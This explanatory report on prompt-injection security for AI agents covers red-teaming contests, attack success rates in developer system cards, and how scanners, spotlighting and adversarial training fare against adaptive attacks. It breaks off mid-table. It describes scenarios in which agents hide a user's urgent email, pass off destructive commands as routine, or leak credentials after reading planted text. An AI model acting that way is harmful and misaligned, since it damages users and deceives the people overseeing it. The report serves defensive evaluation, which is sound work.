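Public contests bring in far more attackers than a small team of experts and pay them for success. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest that the security company Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 participants competed for $171,800 in prizes. They made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios and produced more than 60,000 policy violations. Every model failed repeatedly, on every type of forbidden behaviour.

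In one scenario, the agent is a medical clerk with a tool that can open any of 100 patients' records. Its system prompt says to look up only the current patient, and the participant tries to obtain another patient's records. The clerk is a confused deputy, and only the model's obedience protects the records. Some of the contest's successful attacks therefore depended on poor product design as well as a weak model.

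Indirect injections succeeded much more often than direct ones.

| Type of violation | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of confidentiality | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| Prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Conflicting objective | 7.0% | No figure |
| All | 5.7% | 27.1% |

The totals are not directly comparable because the mix of violations differs, but the gap is also wide within each type of violation that has both figures. The gap fits the concern that developers have trained models to resist attacks from users but have given less attention to attacks in documents, though the contest did not test that explanation.

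These percentages are shares of user sessions. The overall rate was 12.7% by that measure, but dividing the successes by the 1.8 million attempts gives about 3.4%. A buyer comparing a vendor's figure with a contest's has to know what each is a percentage of.

The contest also produced a benchmark of 4,700 attacks, which the researchers replayed against 19 models, including some that had not taken part. The models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios when they faced one attack per scenario, and for most models the share approached 100% when they faced ten. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* treats this high failure rate as a main result. The rate shows that the models shared weaknesses, but the researchers had chosen these attacks because they worked.

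### Attacks that stay hidden from the user

Gray Swan's next contest, in late 2025, generally required the agent to conceal the attack as well as carry it out. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues published the results in March 2026 in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* Over three weeks, 464 participants made about 272,000 indirect injection attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The 41 scenarios covered 18 agents with tools for jobs such as email and shopping, 15 coding agents, and eight agents that operated a computer through its screen.

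In one of the email scenarios, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent messages. The inbox contains a reminder of an important contract deadline and a marketing email that the participant partly controls. In a successful attack, the assistant marks the reminder as read, leaves it out of the summary and presents the rest as usual. The user may miss the deadline without learning why. The attack sends no data out of the mailbox, so blocking outbound channels would not prevent it.

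A user might discover such an attack in the agent's log of tool calls, but the logs are long and most people read only the final reply. If that reply conceals the attack, the user loses the best chance to stop the agent or limit the damage. In many scenarios the reply also had to actively mislead the user, for example by describing a destructive command as routine maintenance.

Most attacks went through two checks. Code determined whether the agent had taken the forbidden action. A language model, which did not see the injected text, then scored whether the final reply hid the attack and met any other conditions for that scenario. Gray Swan's own summary, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026), slightly overstates this by describing concealment as a condition of every success, since seven scenarios used only the check on the action.

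Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But participants succeeded at least once against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The final results exclude a four-scenario pilot round.

Requiring concealment lowered these rates considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the forbidden action in about 16% of attempts, but only about 53% of those also passed the judge that checked the reply for concealment, which gives the published rate of 8.5%. For Opus 4.5, about 24% of the forbidden actions also passed the judge. If an agent stole data and then admitted it, the contest would usually count the attack as a failure, even though the data had already leaked.

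Agents with ordinary tools were the most vulnerable, at 4.8%, compared with 3.1% for computer use and 2.5% for coding. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that the coding scenarios were harder to attack because they came from transcripts of real coding sessions, which resemble the material developers use in safety training. If so, some of the higher rates in the other two settings may come from artificial scenarios and overstate the risk in real products.

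### How well attacks carry over to other models

After the contest, the researchers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The 44 that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. Attacks found on a weak model rarely worked on a strong one. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B, an open model from Alibaba, worked on Opus 4.5, and only 1% worked on its smaller relative Sonnet 4.5.

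CAISI, which helped with the analysis, highlights the same pattern in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. A company that uses a weaker model is exposed to attacks written for other products as well as its own. A stronger model gives some protection against low-effort, widely shared attacks but much less against a skilled attacker. Dziemian writes that somebody who breaks the most robust model can probably break everything, but this is somewhat overstated because success rates were sometimes below half.

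Some of the carry-over may also come from how people competed. Participants could take a method that had worked on one model and adapt it for the next, so attacks on Opus 4.5 may have included methods that had already beaten weaker models. The top 50 participants were responsible for about 88% of the activity. One template worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with only minor changes, and every example of it came from a single person.

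### Capability is a poor guide to security

Buyers can't assume that a more capable model will be either safer or better at carrying out an attacker's orders. Dziemian and colleagues compared the attack success rates with scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. More capable models resisted attacks slightly better, but the correlation was only −0.31 and could easily have arisen by chance (*p* = 0.3). With 13 models, a correlation needs to be stronger than about 0.55 to be statistically significant, so the contest can't rule out a moderate link.

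Comparisons between individual models are more informative. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, both scored around 85% on the science questions, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. Among Anthropic's models, which presumably had similar safety training, resistance improved with capability. Attacks succeeded 1.3% of the time on Haiku 4.5, 1.0% on Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% on Opus 4.5. But a developer's more capable model is not always much safer. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was far larger than its GPT-4o and did better on capability tests, yet it was not correspondingly harder to attack in the 2025 contest.

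A model's resistance to prompt injection seems to depend more on how its developer trains it than on how capable it is. This explains why AgentDojo's early finding that more capable models were easier to attack has not held up. Weaker models had been safer because they could not complete the attacker's task, but most models now can.

### Whether the rates are an upper bound

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability, which is how often an agent fails in one response to one injection. Unlike a typical outside attacker, participants could read the whole conversation before writing the injection, knew exactly which action the agent had to take, and saw the agent's response at once. Someone attacking a real mailbox would have to guess the user's request and find out which tools the assistant had.

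The organisers also asked vendors to switch off any filters around the models, and most models ran without step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning may make attacks slightly less likely to succeed. When the researchers reran the successful attacks, 30% worked on Kimi K2 with reasoning and 35% without it.

Other features of the contest lower the success rates. Each attacker had only one chance to influence the agent in a conversation, whereas a real attacker might send several emails that build on each other. The concealment rule excluded many harmful actions. The count of attempts also includes participants' experiments. Participants made about 272,000 attempts but, after seeing the agent's responses, submitted only about 68,000 for judging, and nearly 13% of those succeeded.

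A real attacker can experiment too, often on a private copy of the product, and send the victim only the version that works. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models they had first worked on, at least half worked again. For a patient attacker, the 0.5% for Opus 4.5 therefore mostly measures how long it takes to find a working attack, and is a much weaker guide to how often a finished attack will work on a victim in a similar situation. The researchers found no sign that the search got harder, since successes rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the contest.

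Attackers don't always need to see the assistant's responses. In an earlier contest, participants emailed an assistant without seeing its replies, and some still succeeded. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the adaptive prompt injection challenge LLMail-Inject* (2025) quotes a winner who would have liked to see the replies and pointed out that a real attacker would first test on their own accounts.

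In a 2026 public challenge, Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email an OpenClaw agent and try to make it reveal a secret. Willison (2026) reports that about 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts and nobody succeeded. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and its prompt included explicit rules against acting on instructions in email.

This is good evidence that casual attackers can fail completely against a strong model. But participants made only three attempts each on average, compared with nearly 600 in Gray Swan's contest. They also faced only one scenario, whereas Gray Swan's contest had 37, and Opus 4.5 resisted every attack in 24 of those but failed in the other 13.

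Dziemian argues that even a rate of 0.5% is serious because an agent may process thousands of outside inputs a day. But that rate applies only to attacks, and nearly all of those inputs are harmless. Khodayari and colleagues found injections on only about eight web pages per million, so an agent reading random pages would seldom meet one, let alone one as good as a contest entry. The risk is much greater for an agent that someone targets, because that person can keep sending new attacks.

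### Whether the agent reads the planted text at all

In these tests, the agent always receives the injection. A real assistant may search thousands of documents and retrieve only the few that best match the user's question. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planted text gets retrieved.

Many search tools turn the question and every document into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then fetch the documents closest to the question. Chang and colleagues tested this kind of search on 11 standard document collections, on subjects such as news, finance and scientific papers. When they added ordinary malicious text to a collection and asked natural questions, the search never retrieved it, because genuine documents on the subject always matched better.

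Once researchers tailored the planted text to the question, the search retrieved it almost every time across eight embedding models. The tailoring cost as little as $0.21 per question and didn't require seeing the other documents. In a full demonstration of the attack, a user asked a group of agents running GPT-4o to summarize emails on a common subject. In about 80% of trials, one planted email got the agents to steal the keys used to log in to other computers.

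The attacker still has to predict what the user will ask and have access to the same system for representing meaning that the product uses, which many companies rent from a public provider. Questions are easier to predict in an office where people often ask about expenses or contracts. Aim Labs, which found EchoLeak, made retrieval more likely by covering many workplace topics in one email.

These results help explain why so much planted text on the web has no visible effect. They don't show that assistants that read every new message or support ticket as it arrives are safe, because an attacker's text can reach those assistants without being retrieved by a search. GPT-4o is an old model, so the 80% is a poor guide to how a current agent would behave after retrieving the email. The finding about retrieval may well be less outdated, because it depends on the search system.

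### Later rounds

Gray Swan has kept the contest going, with new scenarios and models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* lists rounds in April, June, July and August 2026. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that the human contest was close to saturation by the autumn, and that attacks carried over from it succeeded less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude.

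That is progress, since attacks from the earlier contest had succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. But attacks carried over from another model are old attacks, like those that succeeded 11% of the time in CAISI's experiment. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* reports that every model tested was significantly less resistant to more capable automated attackers. People may be running out of new ideas for attacks while the models still have weaknesses.

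Gray Swan has since opened a three-week public bug bounty, a contest that pays for each flaw found, sponsored by Reflection and other developers. It covers indirect injection against the agent software that companies use, whereas earlier contests mostly simulated the agents' tools and surroundings. Reflection, which has entered its own model, calls it the largest and most realistic challenge of its kind.

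## What model developers measure and publish

A company choosing a model can rarely run its own contest, so it relies largely on the system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's safety tests at release. Anthropic and OpenAI now publish attack success rates for prompt injection in their cards, and those rates have fallen considerably since late 2025. How much a low rate should reassure a buyer depends on how many attempts the attacker had, which attacks the testers used and what other defenses protected the model.

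### How a small rate grows with repeated attempts

In its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, published in late 2025, Anthropic used Agent Red Teaming, the Gray Swan benchmark that came out of the 2025 contest. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten, and 63% with a hundred. Competing models did worse, with rates as high as 92%.

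Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the result of one has no effect on the next. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so all *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For Opus 4.5, *p* is 0.047. The formula predicts about 38% at ten attempts, fairly close to the measured rate, and about 99% at a hundred, which is much too high.

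As in CAISI's test of repeated attacks, the main reason is probably that some scenarios are harder to break than others. If half of them were impossible to break and each attempt in the other half succeeded 9.4% of the time, the average success rate would still be 4.7%. But the attacker would break only about 31% of scenarios within ten attempts and could never break more than 50%. The attempts also resemble each other, so if one trick fails, a slight variation on it will probably fail too.

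Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) has a clearer example. When the model operated a computer through its screen, an average of 0.54% of attacks succeeded. The attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, and all the successes came in one scenario, where about 7.5% of attempts worked. The formula, applied to the average, predicts success in about nine scenarios. The average also greatly understates the risk for a company whose product resembles the one where attacks succeeded. At 7.5%, an attacker has a 79% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts.

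The formula can also underestimate an attacker's success, because an attacker who learns from each failure improves over time. The attempts can also target different people. Anthropic points out in its September card for Claude Fable 5.1 that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes.

### The rates since late 2025

By mid-2026, Agent Red Teaming had become so easy that it no longer distinguished Anthropic's models from each other. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan injection benchmark. It also retired Agent Red Teaming that month, in its card for Claude Sonnet 5.

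Its replacement covers only indirect injection. The first edition had 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, selected from contest entries because they worked on several models. Each attack is designed to cause irreversible harm, such as stealing private data, deleting files or making an unauthorised payment.

| Model | Gray Swan attack set | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Agent Red Teaming | 4.7% | 63% within 100 |
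| Opus 4.8 | Early 2026 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 |
| Opus 5 | Early 2026 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |
| Opus 5 | First half of 2026 | 0.4% | 4.8% within 15 |
| Fable 5.1 | First half of 2026 | 0.1% | 1.0% within 15 |

The attacks changed after Opus 4.5, so the drop from its row to the next can't be attributed entirely to better models. Comparisons within a single set of attacks are more reliable, and they show real progress.

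Tests of computer use show a similar fall. VentureBeat reports that an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded against Opus 4.6 78.6% of the time without safeguards outside the model and 57.1% with them. Without these safeguards, Opus 4.8 failed in seven of 14 scenarios and Opus 5 failed in one.

Progress hasn't been steady, though. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, without safeguards, was less resistant to injection than Opus 4.7, a result highlighted on the blog cozypet. A model's rank also depends on the task. In the July card, attacks succeeded less often on Sonnet 5 than on Opus 5 when the models used a browser (0.93% against 3.70%), but more often when they operated a whole computer (2.25% against 0.54%).

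Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September. The model's *System Card* (2026) reports that it did about as well as or better than Opus 5 on every injection test, but also that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. The opening summary of *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) mentions only the greater resistance to injection. *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, Anthropic's guide for developers, lists pasted text in user messages among the things they may need to handle. Pasted text may be the source of the weakness, since text that a user copies from an email reaches the model as if the user had written it.

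Cheaper models have also become better at resisting prompt injection, which matters because companies use them for large volumes of routine work. In October, *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported this improvement for Claude Haiku 5.5. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November with another set of injection tests (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*), so the September figures no longer describe the company's latest models.

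### OpenAI's 99.79% and 8.5%

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections in the company's internal tests, up from 96.23%. On Gray Swan's benchmark, an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario succeeded 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% against the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

These figures measure different things. The internal figure is for single attacks, of which 0.21% succeeded. At that rate, the formula gives about a 3% chance of success within 15 attempts, and the real chance would be lower because scenarios differ in difficulty. The number of attempts therefore explains only part of the gap between 0.21% and 8.5%.

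Much of the rest probably comes from the attacks themselves. OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, supplied the internal tests, and OpenAI used the GPT-Red approach to train Astra. A model can become very good at resisting one attacker's style without improving as much against others. The results fit this explanation, because the internal failure rate fell about 18-fold while the rate on Gray Swan's benchmark fell about threefold.

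Sol's result was very different in another test in the same card. OpenAI gave each agent a browsing task and access to a simulated message board, where posts urged the agent to disclose private information or approve illicit access. Sol followed such instructions 52% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI classes this as a test of communication between agents, but a planted post that redirects an agent is also an indirect injection. The company repeatedly revised the test to provoke bad behaviour, so the 52% rate is a poor guide to ordinary use. The gap between Sol's two results shows how much a model's apparent resistance depends on the situation the testers choose.

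OpenAI also measures leaks caused by an agent's own mistakes. It gave agents tasks in realistic workplace programs, with ambiguous instructions, similar resources and complicated permissions. Astra's data exfiltration rate was 4.3% without OpenAI's default policy on when to ask the user for approval, and 4.5% with it. The same policy had cut Sol's rate from 14.1% to 8.8%. These tasks were deliberately difficult, but a company worried about confidential data needs to consider such leaks as well as the injection rate.

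### Why one model gets several scores

The same model can get a worse score when the attacks are newer. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the attack success rate within 15 attempts against Opus 5 rose from 2.0% in Anthropic's July card to 4.8% in its September card. For Sol, the rate was 20.0% in Anthropic's July card and 27.0% in OpenAI's September card. The later versions of the benchmark added attacks from the second quarter of 2026. The test conditions also changed somewhat, so newer attacks may not explain the whole increase.

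Anthropic warns in both cards that fixed sets of attacks can give false reassurance, as CAISI's experiment showed. Like Anthropic, OpenAI has retired tests that became too easy, in its case two older injection tests on which recent models had almost perfect scores.

Anthropic's coding results show how much a better attacker can change the outcome. To produce them, Gray Swan trained an automated attacker, Shade, on 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models. It then ran Shade unchanged against newer models in the same scenarios, with 200 attempts in each. In September it added a stronger version, trained for longer on more varied attacks. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded when the models used step-by-step reasoning. Probes are a safeguard that inspects tool results before the model acts on them.

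| Model | Older Shade, July | Older Shade, September | Stronger Shade | Stronger Shade, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.56% | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |
| Fable 5.1 | No figure | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |

The stronger attacker succeeded against Opus 5 nine times out of ten and broke all 40 scenarios, even with probes, two months after the results in the July card had made Opus 5 seem almost immune to injection while coding. Fable 5.1 did worse than Opus 5 against the older attacker but better against the stronger one.

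Anthropic describes the new test as highly permissive because the attacker practised on the same scenarios it later faced. Real attackers rarely know their target so well, and repeated attempts make them more likely to be noticed. The 90.93% rate therefore doesn't reliably predict what a business would experience. But the older attacker had also practised on those scenarios, so a more realistic test doesn't explain its lower rates.

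The smaller rise for Opus 5, from 0.56% to 2.68%, has a different cause. Some recent Claude models have filters for requests that appear to involve hacking or biological misuse. When the hacking filter blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic first included these substitutions in its tests in September. Against the older version of Shade, Opus 4.8 supplied 57% of the valid responses in the Opus 5 test and 95% in the Fable 5.1 test.

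So a safeguard against one kind of misuse made the product more vulnerable to another. In the Fable 5.1 coding tests, every successful attack hit a response from Opus 4.8. None worked in the requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, 369 against the older attacker and 2,826 against the stronger one. This result is encouraging, but the filter may have diverted the most dangerous attacks and left Fable 5.1 with easier ones. The substitution made no visible difference on Gray Swan's general benchmark. Anthropic says it is working on how the filters interact.

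A settings mistake can also produce a misleading rate. Gray Swan found that some tests labelled as running without step-by-step reasoning had used it. For Opus 5 in computer use, the published rate without reasoning rose from 0.39% in July to 3.57% in September, and the number of broken scenarios rose from one to four. The September run also included substitutions by older models, so the correction may not account for the whole change.

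### Comparing one developer with another

A buyer can't choose a model by comparing the headline figures from different cards. In Anthropic's July browser test, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 3.70% of attempts and in 11 of 129 scenarios (8.5%). Astra's rate on Gray Swan's benchmark was also 8.5%, but the attacks, the tasks and the number of attempts all differed.

The closest comparison comes from Gray Swan's benchmark for the first half of 2026. Anthropic's results use 1,804 attacks and OpenAI's use 1,810, and both allow 15 attempts. Fable 5.1 failed 1.0% of the time, Astra 8.5%, and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash 9.2%. Most other models in Anthropic's comparison failed between 24% and 53% of the time.

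Even in this comparison, the test conditions differed. OpenAI tested a version of Astra with safeguards on, while Anthropic's models ran without protections specific to injection. Anthropic understands that Gray Swan tested the other developers' models through their public services, which may include safeguards. These differences should mostly help Anthropic's competitors, so Fable 5.1's lead is probably real. The gap between Astra and Gemini 3.7 Flash is too small to rank them confidently.

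Contest entrants also tailor their attacks to the models they are targeting, which puts those models at a disadvantage on any benchmark that reuses the attacks. Anthropic's July card marks the result for Gemini 3.1 Pro as not directly comparable for this reason. The September card reports results only for models that the contests had not targeted.

Versions within a model family also differ in how vulnerable they are. In the July comparison, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version, compared with 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna. A company that reads about Sol and then buys Luna to save money gets a considerably more vulnerable model.

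Google has published less detail about some of its models. According to VentureBeat, its card for Gemini 3 gave relative improvements without absolute rates, so a reader can't tell whether the attack success rate fell from 80% to 40% or from 2% to 1%. Early in 2026, VentureBeat described Anthropic as the only developer that published absolute rates, but OpenAI has since published them in its Astra card.

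Anthropic's July card reports that attackers succeeded against Meta's Muse Spark 16.5% of the time within 15 attempts, the lowest rate in the card for a model not made by Anthropic. Anthropic has a commercial interest in such comparisons, but there is no sign that it made its competitors look worse than they were. OpenAI's own card gives a higher failure rate for Sol than Anthropic's card does.

It is easier for outsiders to check how clearly developers report their tests than to repeat those tests. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares system cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for transparency and verifiability but does not test the models. Gray Swan's benchmark is the closest thing to a shared independent measurement, although the developers helped build it.

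### Whether Opus 5 solved browser injection

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* points to the most impressive result in the July card. Anthropic tested Opus 5 in its Claude Cowork product with injections written by professional red-teamers. The attacker had ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios, and none succeeded, even though every injection reached the model.

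The Decoder notes that this zero applies only with auto mode on. Auto mode combines probes with a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls, so an attack has to get past both as well as the model. Without these safeguards, attacks succeeded in 11 scenarios.

The safeguards appear to have provided much of the protection. Without them, Opus 4.8 failed in 81 of the 129 scenarios, and 31.5% of all attempts succeeded. With auto mode on, one attempt in 1,290 succeeded. In September, Anthropic repeated the test with 110 scenarios. No attack got through auto mode against Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Fable 5.1, and the only success against Fable 5 came after Opus 4.8 had taken over. These results are strong evidence that auto mode stops this type of attack.

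Finding no successful attacks in 129 scenarios is limited evidence that no attack would work. If 2.3% of similar scenarios were breakable, a sample of 129 would contain none of them about 5% of the time, because (1 − 0.023)¹²⁹ is about 0.05. This calculation assumes that future attackers would be no better than those in the test.

According to the September card, the red-teamers developed the browser attacks against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then applied them to newer models. The attackers therefore had no chance to adapt to Opus 5 or to auto mode. The September browser results include no stress test comparable to the stronger Shade. Auto mode might well do better than the probes did in coding, since it also checks the agent's actions, but these results can't show whether it does.

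The finding is also specific to Anthropic's own products, so a company that builds a browser agent on Opus 5 would have to supply comparable safeguards itself. Claude Cowork runs probes even with auto mode off, but the card gives no browser results for probes alone. It also doesn't report how often auto mode blocked legitimate actions in the browser test, which would affect whether users leave it on. A test of planted text would miss flaws such as the fake clicks in Claude for Chrome, where the attacker supplied no text.

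Anthropic's language has been more cautious than the headline. *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*, which Anthropic published when it released Opus 4.5, called injection "far from a solved problem", and the Opus 5 card claims only improvement. Earlier cards included results from a live bug bounty in which people attacked the newest model directly, but Anthropic was still setting up the bounty for Opus 5 when it published the July card. A bounty in which people could keep revising their attacks against auto mode would test the claim much better than another fixed set.

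## How well filters and training hold up when attackers adapt

A company can try to filter out injections before the model reads them, or choose a model whose developer has trained it not to obey them. Developers of both kinds of defence often report that almost no attacks get through, but they have usually tested only fixed attacks. As CAISI's experiment showed, those results can be a poor guide to how a defence performs against adaptive attacks, which attackers revise in response to that defence.

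### How four common defences work

A content scanner is a separate model that classifies text as safe or suspicious before the main model receives it. Many are small language models trained on a mix of harmless text and known injections. If the scanner flags an email or web page, the software typically withholds it from the main model. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) points out that a scanner has to be fast, which usually means it is less capable than the model it protects. It may miss a disguised instruction that the main model can decode and follow. A scanner as capable as the main model would make every request slower and more expensive.

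Spotlighting, a technique from Microsoft, marks untrusted content so that the model can recognise it as data. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes three versions. The software can put markers at the start and end of a document, insert a marker throughout the text, or encode the whole document in a form the model can decode. The system prompt explains the marking and tells the model not to obey any instructions in the marked content.

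In tests on then-current OpenAI models, spotlighting cut attack success from more than 50% to below 2%. But all 1,000 test documents contained variations on one simple attack, which tried to make the model reply with a single word. Hines and colleagues advised against the version that uses start and end markers, because an attacker who learned the system prompt could imitate them. They suggested changing the markers at random for each request. Encoding the documents worked best, but only the most capable models could still do their tasks well with encoded text.

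Google later tried inserting markers into emails for its Gemini model. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that the markers worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the attack, so they would probably protect less well in some languages. If so, they did less to help the model tell where text came from than the technique's name suggests.

An instruction hierarchy ranks the sources of text in the context: the system prompt, then the user's message, then tool results. The model's developer trains it to follow the higher-ranked source when two conflict. Red Hat cites improvements of 10% to 63% over untrained models, with the trained models succeeding 72% to about 95% of the time, depending on the test. It considers one failure in 20 too many. It also objects that the model's developer fixes the ranking during training. The company that builds the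 product usually knows better which of its data sources deserve trust.

SecAlign trains a model on documents that contain injections. Each document comes with two possible responses, and the model learns to prefer the one that does the user's task over the one that obeys the injection. Meta-SecAlign is a later version intended for agents. Both use injections that people designed or software produced from templates. A developer can instead train on attacks that another model invents, as OpenAI does with GPT-Red.

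### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaking. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates close to zero. When the team adapted its attacks to each defence, it achieved success rates above 90% against most of them.

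Meta-SecAlign's developers reported that the fixed attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded 2% of the time, but an automated search for attacks raised the rate to 96%. StruQ, which trains a model to respond as if the injection weren't there, failed in every case tested. Data Sentinel's developers reported that the detector missed almost no attacks, but an adaptive attacker evaded it every time and got the model to do a different task with more than 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

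The table directly compares several defences for Gemini 2.5 Pro on AgentDojo. The second column gives the share of 97 ordinary tasks the agent completed when not under attack. MELON, in the second-to-last row, runs the agent again without the user's request and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls both times.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Success of a fixed attack | Success of adaptive search |
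|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% |
| Repeating the user's request after the content | 73% | 21% | 95% |
| PromptGuard (scanner) | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor (Google's scanner) | 59% | 28% | 90% |
| Protect AI (scanner) | 39% | 15% | 90% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% |
| PIGuard (scanner) | 39% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never succeeded against PIGuard or MELON. Attackers who adapted could still get past PIGuard, though a successful search typically took 46 tries instead of 13. PIGuard also reduced the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 72 of 97 to 38.

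Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants. Together, the participants broke all 29 scenarios that the automated search also attempted, while the search broke 69%. This comparison somewhat overstates the human advantage, because many people competed against a single run of the search. Among participants who tried all 29, the best broke about three quarters of them.

A defence that stops most attempts can still fail when many people attack it. In one contest, the MELON defence cut the success rate of submissions against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 11.1% to 0.4%, but participants still got past it 69 times across all the models in the contest.

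The automated search had advantages that a real attacker might lack. It could make up to 800 tries in each scenario, and it received each scanner's confidence score. An outsider wouldn't normally see that score, although anyone can download an open scanner such as PromptGuard and practise on it. The researchers wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, and did not measure how expensive that would be for a criminal. They still consider scanners useful against unsophisticated attacks, which make up most of those found in searches of the public web.

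### How GPT-Red trains other models

Nasr and colleagues argue, based on earlier work on image recognition, that training on attacks gives real protection only if the attacks keep improving during training. OpenAI trains GPT-Red this way, using self-play in which an attacker and several defender models learn at the same time.

In each round, a defender works on an ordinary task, such as handling email, and GPT-Red can change one thing the defender will read. GPT-Red has a goal, such as extracting simulated private data, and can test drafts on the defender before submitting a final attack. Automatic checks reject any attack that changes something a real outsider couldn't control. GPT-Red earns a reward if a valid attack achieves the goal. The defender earns its reward for ignoring the attack and finishing the user's task, so it gains little by stopping work. The software then updates both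 models and starts another round.

OpenAI spent about as much computing power on GPT-Red as on the reinforcement learning stage of its recent GPT-5 models. It then used GPT-Red's attacks to help train GPT-5.6.

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human testers by recreating Gray Swan's late 2025 contest with scenarios that GPT-Red had not trained on. GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human testers. GPT-5.1 had learned an instruction hierarchy but had not been through self-play training, so the result also shows that the hierarchy gave little protection against a strong attacker.

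Part of GPT-Red's lead probably came from being able to test its drafts. The ordinary GPT-5.5 model did about as well as people when it wrote a single untested attack, and much better once it could practise on the defender. OpenAI cautions that GPT-Red isn't better than people at everything, since people may think of scenarios or types of attack that it would miss.

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6's general capabilities and looked for needless refusals to check that the model had not become more secure simply by doing less. OpenAI found that normal capabilities were unaffected.

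Other training has reduced performance on ordinary tasks much more. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small Llama model on injections by having it imitate recorded correct actions. The model completed 39 of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks before this training but only 15 or 16 afterwards, depending on which attacks it had trained on.

### Whether resistance to one attacker carries over

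GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. OpenAI also tested GPT-5.6 on harder material kept out of training, including the more successful half of one group of GPT-Red's attacks, several whole datasets and every task in which an agent writes code. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of these attacks. Mislabelled and ambiguous cases lower the scores slightly, but much of the resistance clearly carried over to this material and a good deal did not. Sol's 27% failure rate on Gray Swan's benchmark, with 15 attempts, is consistent with this.

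How well training carries over may depend on how varied the attacks are. When OpenAI trained an attacker against a single defender, the attacker often came to rely on a narrow set of tricks. Adding more defenders, each resistant to different attacks, made it target each one's weaknesses. In a run with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one didn't always work on the other eight.

He et al. tested the effect of training models on attacks that repeat one another. They ran two published automated attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against small models on 560 practice tasks and kept every attack that worked. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and RL-Hammer on 33%. The researchers trained a separate copy of each model on each attacker's collection, then tried three unfamiliar attacks on 40 tasks from AgentDojo. The table shows how many tasks the most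 successful of the three attacks hijacked. It also includes a third attacker, PIPETTE, which the researchers built to look for new strategies.

| Model and measure | RL-Hammer | PISmith | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B: attacks collected | 4,282 | 7,132 | 8,299 |
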